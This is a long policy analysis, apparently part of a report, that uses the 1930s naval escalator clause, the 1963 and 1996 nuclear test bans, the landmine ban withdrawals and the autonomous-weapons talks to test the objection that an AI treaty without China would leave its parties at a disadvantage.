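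The United States and Britain invoked Article 25 at the end of March. *Navy Strength*, in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, reports that France held back and said it would not build larger ships unless another European power did so first. Consultations opened in London on 12 April, and *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* describes wide disagreement among the three. France wanted the smallest possible increase. It feared that without a new ceiling the navies of continental Europe would start building larger ships, perhaps in the smaller classes too. Britain wanted some ceiling, even a high one, partly because it had to announce its plans to Germany and the Soviet Union. The United States wanted no ceiling.

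On 30 June they agreed to raise the limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000 and keep the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard, Duff Cooper, who was in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that the new tonnage was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure all three would accept. He added that Britain would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped the other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a matching protocol the same day, while Britain was still waiting for the Soviet reply. Italy acceded to the new limit in December.

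The new limit came less than five months after the notes in Tokyo. The clause worked without Japan's cooperation because the parties treated its silence as an answer. In the example of A, B and C, such a clause partly solves the problem that inspectors have nothing to check in C. The parties need only agree on how much suspicion is enough to release them, without having to prove that an outsider has broken a rule it never accepted.

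It had two weaknesses, though. First, Germany, which had not caused the problem, was also allowed to build battleships 10,000 tons larger. France had warned of something close to this, and Britain could only set an example by limiting its own ships to 40,000 tons. Second, the parties matched the ships they thought Japan was building, but the actual ships, the Yamato class, carried 18.1-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons.

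### Did Japan's exit leave the others behind?

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026) argues against signing any AI agreement with Beijing and cites Japan's departure as one of two historical warnings. According to the paper, the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer recognised, and the treaty favoured the country willing to abandon it.

Under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, notice by any one party ended the treaty for all of them, so Japan's notice freed the United States and Britain on the same day as it freed Japan. R Street's account is therefore legally wrong where it describes a party leaving a treaty while its former partners "remain constrained". The limits that bound the United States and Britain in 1937 were new ones, which they accepted with an escalator clause, knowing that Japan was outside.

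Zimm writes that Japan's navy began designing the oversized battleships as soon as Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, which gave it a head start of several years over governments still designing to 35,000 tons. Japan had also cheated while it was a member. Zimm gives the example of the carriers Hiryu and Soryu, which Japan listed at 10,500 tons when they exceeded 18,000. A clause about outsiders would not have addressed that advantage, because it came from breaking the treaty.

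The treaties mostly did not leave the United States weaker in cruisers, destroyers and submarines than it would otherwise have been, because it did not build all it was allowed. In the early 1920s, when these ships had no total limit, TIME reported that the country would need 21 more cruisers to reach the 5:5:3 ratio with Britain and Japan in that class, while the other two needed none. The 1930 treaty then allowed it some 114,000 tons more cruisers than Japan. But Japan's figures described ships it already had, according to a newspaper in Papers Past, and much of the American allowance was still to be built.

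In 1934 Congress passed a bill to bring the navy up to treaty strength over seven years. It provided for a carrier, 65 destroyers and 30 submarines, TIME reported. The destroyers came to 99,200 tons, about two-thirds of the destroyer tonnage the treaty allowed, although some would have replaced worn-out ships. American naval officers and their allies in Congress had long complained that the treaties weakened the navy, but Congress had never funded a fleet as large as the treaties allowed.

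By 1936 Japan's fleet had close to 70% of the American fleet's overall tonnage, the ratio at which Japanese planners thought they could win. American underbuilding explains only part of this. If both countries had built to every ceiling in the two treaties, Japan would have had about 64% of the American total, compared with the 60% in capital ships that it had agreed to in 1922. So the concessions of 1930 account for perhaps half of the rise from 60% to nearly 70%, and R Street has a better case against those concessions than against Japan's exit.

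Britain, by contrast, had a full allowance of battleships, and the treaties of 1922 and 1930 together stopped it from replacing them until 1937, apart from two new ships. The treaties did restrict a compliant party in this case, but they restricted Japan in the same way and for as long. When the limit on battleship size rose in 1938, Britain chose to stay 5,000 tons below it.

Few people in Washington or London thought in 1936 that Japan had gained the upper hand. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, American and British leaders were confident of winning any naval race, and a Los Angeles newspaper welcomed one. The article cites the historian Stephen Pelz, who dates the start of the race to the failure of that conference. According to *America and Japan*, in Papers Past, Carl Vinson, who wrote the 1934 bill, had promised that America would lay down five ships for every three that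 Japan did.

The real figures were more lopsided. In June 1940 Congress authorised a doubling of the fleet's tonnage. By Zimm's count, the United States had 82 surface warships under construction on 1 December 1941 and Japan had 21. The treaties had allowed Japan well over half of America's tonnage, but after leaving them it was building only about one ship for every four American ones. *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a thesis on American intelligence between the wars, reaches a similar conclusion. The Americans misjudged Japanese tactics and technology but understood how weak Japanese industry was, which mattered more for the long war they planned to fight.

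The best case for R Street's view is that Japan had a favourable ratio from about 1936 to 1941, knew that it would not last, and went to war before it was gone. Its navy had responded to the treaty ratio with relentless training, and *Lying to Ourselves*, an article on the Japanese navy, credits that training with much of the navy's success in the first year of the war. A country that uses a temporary advantage in time can do lasting damage, which is a serious warning for AI, where some people expect a short lead to be decisive. But Japan's example doesn't show that the United States would have been stronger in 1941 without the treaties. That would have required Congress to buy ships in the 1920s that it declined to buy even when the treaties allowed them.

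### What tonnage had that AI capability lacks

R Street also argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". The negotiators of 1922 had to create that measure, because navies weighed their ships in different ways. They defined standard displacement as the weight of a ship complete, manned and ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Anyone with the plans could then work out whether a ship complied with the treaty, and could add up the displacements of a fleet's ships to get its total tonnage.

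Tonnage was less transparent than R Street implies. In October 1942, with the first Yamato-class ship already at sea, American naval intelligence put the class at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns. Japan had encouraged the mistake by calling the guns a "special type" of 40 cm, about 16 inches. American designers first estimated at least 60,000 tons in February 1944, after an aircraft photographed one of the ships, but then rejected that figure because they thought such a ship would be impractical.

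Foreigners could see that the ships existed, because a battleship spends a long time in a large shipyard. The attaché knew how many were under construction in January 1938, years before foreigners knew their size. An AI model's abilities are not visible from outside the building where it runs, and R Street argues that even counting its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gives little idea of what it can do. The closest equivalent to a battleship's hull is probably the data centre. Inspectors can find and measure it, but its size indicates how much computing a developer can do, not what the resulting model can do.

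The difference in speed may matter more for an escalator clause. The first Yamato took about four years to build, so the parties had time to hear rumours, send notes, wait for a reply and negotiate for three months. A 35,000-ton limit also meant the same thing after those four years as before. If the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls to about one sixty-fourth over four years, and a limit set in compute would then permit far more capable systems than the parties intended. The 1938 procedure took nearly five months, which was short compared with the time needed to build a battleship but is most of the roughly seven months by which Chinese AI models trail American ones.

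## Nuclear test bans with and without the holdouts

The naval treaties of the 1930s dealt with outsiders by letting the parties raise a limit. Two later bans on nuclear tests handled outsiders differently. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air even though France and China refused to join. In 1996 negotiators finished a ban on all nuclear explosions that would take effect only after 44 named states had ratified it, and it is still not in force.

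### What the three powers gave up in 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory. A party also may not cause, encourage or take part in a banned test anywhere else. The treaty took effect once the three original parties had ratified it, and any other state could join at any time (Centre for International Law, *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, 1963). A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

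The exception for underground tests made the treaty possible. Kennedy (1963) told senators in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the treaty prohibited only tests the United States could police for itself. Much of the earlier talks had been about inspections inside each other's territory, but those inspections were for underground explosions. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, testified that a violator could not be reasonably sure of hiding an atmospheric test of more than one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT).

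By late September 1963, more than 90 other countries had signed, and only France, China, Albania and North Korea had said they would not, according to *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty. France kept testing in the air until 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, and kept testing in the air until 1980. Neither has signed the treaty, although both later kept to its terms, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

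### The objections in the Senate

The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 after weeks of debate. Most of the debate was about the Soviet Union, which would be a party, and relatively little was about the countries that would stay out.

When China did come up, it was as a way for the Soviets to cheat. In *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), part of the Congressional Record for 11 September, Senator Vance Hartke relayed a worry that Moscow could give nuclear weapons to "Red China" and supervise the tests there. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, answered that this would plainly violate the treaty, that American experts expected to notice it, and that the United States could then withdraw. An opponent still said that the Russians "can use China for their cheating". Fulbright cited the bitter quarrel then under way between the Soviet Union and China as a sign that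 Moscow meant to keep its word, since signing had already done so much damage to its relations with China.

An outsider had already put strain on an earlier limit. In 1958 the Soviet Union and the Western nuclear powers suspended their tests through separate announcements, without a treaty. France had promised nothing and began testing in 1960. The Soviet government said that further French tests might compel it to resume its own, and it resumed them in September 1961. It had prepared for a long time, so France may have been only a pretext. But the Soviets could easily abandon an informal limit, and they could blame a Western country that was free to test.

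The treaty's opponents drew their most serious argument from that episode. Senator Strom Thurmond said the Soviets could prepare in secret, pick their date and break the treaty while the United States was unready, which he called "heads, they win, and tails, we lose". He quoted Kennedy's statement of March 1962 that laboratories in a free society could not stay on standby for an experiment that might never take place. Edward Teller, one of the developers of the hydrogen bomb, imagined the Soviets leaving the treaty in a day and setting off 100 or 500 explosions within a week to test a missile defence. If the results were bad, they would have lost a treaty, but if the results were good, Teller said, "they will have won the world".

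George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, replied that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, so a three-month delay before the United States could test again would not matter much. This seems right for a new warhead, but it is a weaker answer to Teller, who imagined a defence that was already built and needed only a final test.

Opponents also named four things for which they thought the United States needed tests in the air:

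- Very large bombs like those the Soviets had tested. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States could have built them in the 1950s and had repeatedly decided that smaller weapons were more useful.
- Evidence that American missile sites would survive an attack. The Soviets were at least as uncertain about their own, he said, and the United States could make up for its uncertainty with more missiles, spread more widely.
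- A defence against ballistic missiles. Brown said that most of the difficulty lay in detecting and hitting the targets, which had little to do with nuclear tests.
- Warheads that could get through a Soviet defence. Here McNamara conceded something. Underground tests could show whether a warhead would withstand radiation, but could not fully show whether it would withstand blast.

These answers did not persuade John Stennis, whose subcommittee had questioned military and scientific witnesses in closed session. In *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963), he told the Senate that the net military disadvantages were serious and that nothing in the treaty made up for them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the treaty had disadvantages but found them acceptable. Time's *Defense* reported that one of them, the Air Force's Curtis LeMay, said he would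 probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already initialled it.

The chiefs made their support conditional on a large programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the air, and better detection. Kennedy promised to meet these demands, and his administration said it would expand the underground programme beyond what it had planned. Several witnesses worried that the treaty might speed up the arms race.

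### Whether the parties lost ground

The three parties gave up much less than the word "ban" suggests, because they kept testing underground. They carried out hundreds of underground tests over the next decades, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, or UCS (2013). The United States was also far ahead. *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today* records McNamara's statement that the country had warheads in "the tens of thousands". He thought that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and so prolong the American lead, which is the opposite of the one-sided burden objection.

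Kennedy also wrote, more broadly, that no other power, including those outside the treaty, could gain enough from its tests to offset the ability of American forces to survive an attack and strike back. He appears to have been right about France and China. China did not slow down, and it used its years of testing in the air to develop a hydrogen bomb, so the second premise of the objection held. But the American arsenal was still far larger than China's decades later. The first premise was nearly false, because the parties, like the Americans under the INF Treaty, had a good substitute for what they had given up.

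In return, the parties got less fallout. They never again exploded a nuclear weapon in the open air, which greatly reduced fallout worldwide, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Fallout adds up, so each test the three gave up meant less of it for everyone, whatever France and China did. Hartke told the Senate that the treaty would have been useful even if it lasted "a day or a week or a month". A limit on AI would bring this kind of benefit only where each project adds a risk of its own, as in the earlier example.

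The treaty also bound countries that had no bomb when it was written. It now has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and India, Israel and Pakistan are among the signatories. India and Pakistan later tested nuclear weapons underground. Kennedy had expected potential testers to sign. Their willingness to do so may be the best argument for starting without the holdouts, since a state finds it easier to accept a limit on something it cannot yet do.

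### The 44 states of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Substantive negotiations began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block a decision. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks ended without agreement in August 1996, mainly because of India, and that supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September.

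The treaty's supporters could get round a veto in Geneva, but the text gave each of 44 states the power to block it for everyone. It takes effect 180 days after all the states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the drafters listed every member of the Conference on Disarmament that had a nuclear power reactor or research reactor. A reactor was a rough sign that a country might one day be able to make a bomb. The list includes the five established nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel, as well as Algeria, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

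Requiring all 44 states to ratify is demanding. If each had, for illustration, a 95% chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all would ratify would be $0.95^{44}$, or about 10%. For three states it would be 86%. Governments don't decide independently, so the real chance could be higher if ratifications encouraged others, or lower if rivals waited for each other.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, but it is not one of the 44, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to taking effect.

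The ratifying states can hold conferences to press the others to ratify, but they cannot by themselves remove a state from the list of those that must ratify. *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), written for the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, says that the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear".

Russia had taken on no binding burden that the United States had escaped, because the test ban treaty was meant to bind everyone at once and was not in force. Yet Russia revoked its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States, which had said during Trump's first term that it would not seek to ratify, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The long wait for the treaty to enter into force had created a smaller asymmetry between states that had ratified and states that hadn't, and Russia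 removed that asymmetry by revoking its ratification. It remained a signatory, promised not to test unless the United States did, and still welcomed Tonga's ratification.

### What works while the treaty waits

States set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996. Floyd (2026) writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that there have been fewer than a dozen since. Robert Floyd heads the test-ban treaty's organisation, which already runs a monitoring network of more than 300 stations and laboratories in over 90 countries. The network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected every test that North Korea declared.

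It is harder to say how much of the near-halt in testing is due to the treaty. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992, before the negotiations in Geneva had started, but the treaty may have helped to keep countries from resuming tests. The only countries known to have tested since it opened for signature are India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed. As far as anyone can prove, the states that signed but did not ratify have behaved much as if the treaty bound them. However, the three may have declined to sign because they wanted to test, in which case the difference between them and the signatories is weak evidence of the treaty's influence.

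Inspectors cannot visit the site of a suspicious event until the treaty takes effect. Until then, a very small explosion might escape detection, or the network's data might not show whether a tremor was a nuclear test, a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

### The dispute over renewed testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some listeners thought he meant missiles rather than explosions. Trump then said that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan all tested and that he did not want the United States to be the only country that didn't, though Russia and China deny testing.

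Early in 2026, the American government accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations are inconclusive. An inspection might settle the question, but the United States and China are both among the nine states that must still ratify the treaty before inspections can take place.

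The Joint Chiefs had foreseen something similar. According to *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they expected that evidence of a violation would nearly always be ambiguous, and that even with proof, the government would wonder how to justify withdrawal.

*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment that the United States ran later in 2026 to help it recognise the muffled nuclear explosions it accuses China of carrying out. A state can weaken the seismic signal of a bomb by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. American scientists imitated this at the Nevada test site with chemical explosives and radioactive tracers, so the experiment was not a nuclear test.

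Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear test explosions, so a general halt preserves its lead in test data. The argument for resuming tests is that a rival who tests secretly keeps learning while the United States does not. That argument depends on how much a country can learn from explosions small enough to hide, and on whether China and Russia are really conducting them.

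The voluntary halt to nuclear testing still held in mid-November 2026. At that time, Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat, said that Russia would answer any test by the United States or another state with "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures, and that it would be too optimistic to rule out renewed testing (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

### Going ahead or waiting

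If the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had required every nuclear power to ratify the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, it would still not be in force, because France and China never signed it. The three countries would have kept the right to test in the atmosphere, and could have used the refusal of two smaller nuclear powers as an excuse to do so.

If the negotiators of 1996 had required only 30 of the 44 ratifications, the treaty would probably have taken effect long ago, with inspections for its members. But the United States and China could still have stayed outside, and inspectors would have had no right to visit Lop Nur. Russia, after ratifying in 2000, would have been bound by a ban that the United States had not accepted. That would have been a true one-sided burden, and perhaps Russia would never have ratified on those terms.

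In an intermediate design, a treaty takes effect once its members account for a set share of an activity, rather than once particular named states have joined. The ozone treaty does this, and an AI treaty could do it with compute. Negotiators still have to decide whose absence should keep the treaty from taking effect. If a limit is worth having without a particular state, as the 1963 ban was without France, requiring that state's ratification lets it deny everyone the benefit. If the limit would leave its parties worse off without that state, the requirement protects them, but they may wait decades for the treaty to take effect, as the CTBT's supporters have.

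## Weapons bans without the major military powers: landmines and autonomous weapons

The 1997 landmine ban took effect in 1999 without requiring any particular country to join, and the United States, Russia and China never did. No member left for more than 26 years, but five, all neighbours of Russia, left between December 2025 and February 2026. The ban's long history therefore shows what can happen when most of the world gives up a weapon and the strongest armies keep it. Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, may soon have to decide whether to adopt one without the major military powers.

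### What members of the landmine ban give up

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, covers anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years, clear mined land and help victims. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared all their known mined land.

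A few members have not met their obligations. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, notes that Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stocks, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still had mines in 2025.

According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), Bill Clinton championed a landmine treaty early on, but the United States stayed out, arguing that it still needed the mines in Korea. The American Society of International Law notes that India and Israel also stayed out.

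### Why five neighbours of Russia left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. Their *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025) says that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus have grown significantly and that their forces need "flexibility and freedom of choice". The ministers also wanted to signal that their countries would use every necessary measure to defend themselves. *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* (Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs) gives a similar reason, a reassessment of Finland's defence needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

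Leaving takes six months from the date of notice:

| Country | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lebanon joined in the meantime, so the treaty now has 162 members.

Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's order alone would equal more than a quarter of all the mines members have destroyed since the treaty began. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start production in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland.

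Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* gives an explanation close to the one-sided burden objection: Russia's absence from the treaty, together with its conduct in Ukraine, changed how these states saw the risks of "unilateral disarmament". But neither the four ministers nor the Finnish government mentioned that Russia was outside the treaty, and Russian membership might not have kept them in. The United States complained about the INF Treaty because China had the same missiles the United States had given up. Finland and Poland, by contrast, want mines to slow an invading army, and Russia's tanks and infantry would still be across the border even if Russia had joined the ban and destroyed all its mines.

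A ban on a defensive weapon can burden a country that expects to be invaded, even when its enemy accepts the same ban, but it places almost no burden on a country with no dangerous neighbour. At the members' annual meeting in December 2025, New Zealand complained that the final report had not been strong enough about the withdrawals. It was also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, and all five countries are thousands of kilometres from Russia.

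Distance doesn't fully explain this, though. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. Lebanon joined during an armed conflict, and its southern neighbour, Israel, is not a member.

### Ukraine and the rule against leaving in wartime

A member cannot leave the treaty while it is in an armed conflict, which is when its government is most tempted to leave and civilians are most likely to walk over the mines. The rule also gives a country that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. The five governments did not cite the rule as a reason for their timing, but they were able to leave because they were not at war, while Ukraine was at war and could not.

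In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the mine ban treaty during its war with Russia, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy noted Russia had never been a party. The treaty has no provision for suspension. The other members rejected the suspension at their December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, and they consider Ukraine still fully bound by the treaty. The National reports that Ukraine has meanwhile made and used new mines, some 3D-printed or dropped from drones.

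Russia is outside the landmine treaty, and Ukraine, a member, has begun violating it. Ukraine gives Russia's conduct as its reason, which makes the connection clearer than the one between China's absence from the INF Treaty and Russia's violation of it. A treaty can forbid a member at war from using the same weapons as its enemy, but it can do little to restrain a government that thinks its survival is at stake. None of the objecting countries has suggested a way to make Ukraine comply beyond asking it "to further engage" with the treaty's members.

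### Has the ban restrained outsiders?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), at least 22 member states and more than 100 Nobel laureates voiced deep concern about the withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). In response to the claim that the ban puts its members at a disadvantage, supporters mainly argue that countries outside the treaty have also largely stopped making, selling and using mines, and that mines have little military value.

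There is good evidence for the first reply, at least until about 2024. In 2025, Landmine Monitor listed 12 countries outside the mine ban treaty that had not ruled out producing mines, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be making or developing them. It knew of no current production in the other eight, which included China. The United States had made no new mines for decades. By Abramson's account, it had used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and it paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

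It is harder to tell how much of this restraint came from the treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so some of its restraint had other causes. The treaty may have made it politically harder to resume exports, since most American allies had renounced the weapon.

An outsider can also drop its restraint without giving notice. The United States, the strongest outsider, sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. On 2 December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo undoing a policy that had made the country behave much like a member. The memo lifted the geographic limits on where American forces may use the mines and let senior commanders decide when to use types that disarm themselves after a time. The National reports that the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor names the United States as a possible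 new user.

Casualty figures show a similar reversal. The Insider, a Russian news site that relayed the 2026 findings, reports that 7,093 people were killed or injured in 2020, about 4,700 in 2022 and 6,929 in 2025. These figures include casualties from other unexploded weapons and from mines laid long ago, so they are only a rough guide to recent mine use. In Syria, for example, many of the casualties were refugees returning to contaminated land.

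Myanmar and Syria, both outside the Mine Ban Treaty, accounted for half of the world's landmine casualties in 2025. Mines mostly hurt people who live near them, often for years after the fighting ends. A country that lays no mines on its own soil spares its people the harm those mines would cause, even if its neighbours keep using them. But it can't stop an invader from laying mines there, as Russia has done across Ukraine.

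### Are mines worth having?

Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, doubts that mines are effective in modern war. According to The Insider, she says the governments that left the treaty want to show their people that they are doing something, but would do better to invest in advanced equipment. She says everything in Ukraine now revolves around drones, and a mine offers no protection against a drone attack.

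If she is right, the ban takes away little of value, so the first premise of the objection is nearly false for mines. Her argument fits the ministers' statements fairly well, since they said they were partly trying to send a message. That message could deter Russia a little, or reassure voters, even if the mines did not work.

But Russia and Ukraine both keep using mines in the war she cites, and Ukraine does so even though it breaches a treaty and somewhat damages its reputation. Both armies have had years of practice, so their continued use of mines is some evidence that mines work, though armies can be wrong about this. Mines may still stop soldiers on foot even if they are useless against drones. Some delegations at the December meeting argued more carefully that no military use could justify the harm to civilians. That argument leaves open that mines are useful and that a country threatened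 with occupation might weigh the harm differently.

The five members who left probably did bear a burden, though only a Russian attack would show how large it was. There is little sign that most of the other members bore one. The landmine ban therefore supports a narrower objection than its critics make. The absence of the major powers gave members who feared one of those powers a strong reason to leave, but it did not make the treaty a bad bargain for everyone who signed.

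### What an autonomous weapons treaty would ban

Once activated, autonomous weapons can "identify, select and engage targets without human intervention", in the common definition given by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some do not use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a human pilot makes the decisions, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

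The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. For instance, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Supporters of a new treaty want additional rules specific to these weapons. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, both propose banning autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can predict or control well enough, and restricting the rest.

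The difference between banning and restricting a weapon matters a great deal to a country at war. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones launched from hiding places inside Russia. Brekelmans (2026), speaking as Dutch defence minister in *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, said that Ukraine had used AI to train the drones to recognise the aircraft and that they found their targets autonomously. If that account is accurate, a ban on weapons that target people would not obviously cover the drones, because their targets were aircraft. They would fall under the restrictions, so Ukraine's burden would depend on how negotiators worded them.

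Members would also be harder to tell apart from outsiders than under the mine ban. An inspector can identify a violation by finding a stock of mines, but the same drone might wait for a pilot's order or attack by itself, depending on its software. A News notes that public information often does not show how much a human was involved in an attack.

### How countries voted at the United Nations

Most governments want some kind of rules, and the votes against come mainly from states with powerful armies. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution called for very little. Its main practical step was to arrange informal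 exchanges in Geneva, which RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) says were to last three days.

A second resolution, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, demanded that humans keep control of those weapons. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Britain, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic joined the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea in voting against it. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. China did not vote against it, so it presumably abstained.

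In October 2026, a month before the talks in Geneva, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution in which, by the ICRC's count, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. But Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and even a large majority can't decide the outcome in Geneva.

### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, just as India blocked the nuclear test ban at separate talks in Geneva in 1996.

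A group of government experts with a mandate running to 2026 agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November, but left open whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on such a treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. None of the seven borders Russia, and four had also called for stronger criticism of the states that left the mine ban.

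About 100 countries supported binding rules, but The News International's *'Killer robots'* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

The experts got another two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told reporters it was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

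Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which relayed a report by The Guardian. Ukraine fights with drones and no longer keeps to the mine ban, but it may have been open to a protocol because adoption by consensus would require Russia to at least agree to the text. Each state would still choose whether to be bound by it, so Ukraine could also support the talks and refuse the result.

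### The declaration in A Coruña

Non-binding declarations are supposed to avoid this deadlock. The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023, and the third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states attending, 35 endorsed its declaration at the time. The United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

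Earlier declarations had wider support. More than 50 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed the first in The Hague. More than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 names. It includes Ukraine, Finland, France and Britain, but not Poland or the Baltic states.

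The Dutch minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between adopting responsible restrictions and avoiding limits that their adversaries did not face. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on using it responsibly. In his summit speech, he called for "ambition grounded in reality" and said that geopolitics mattered.

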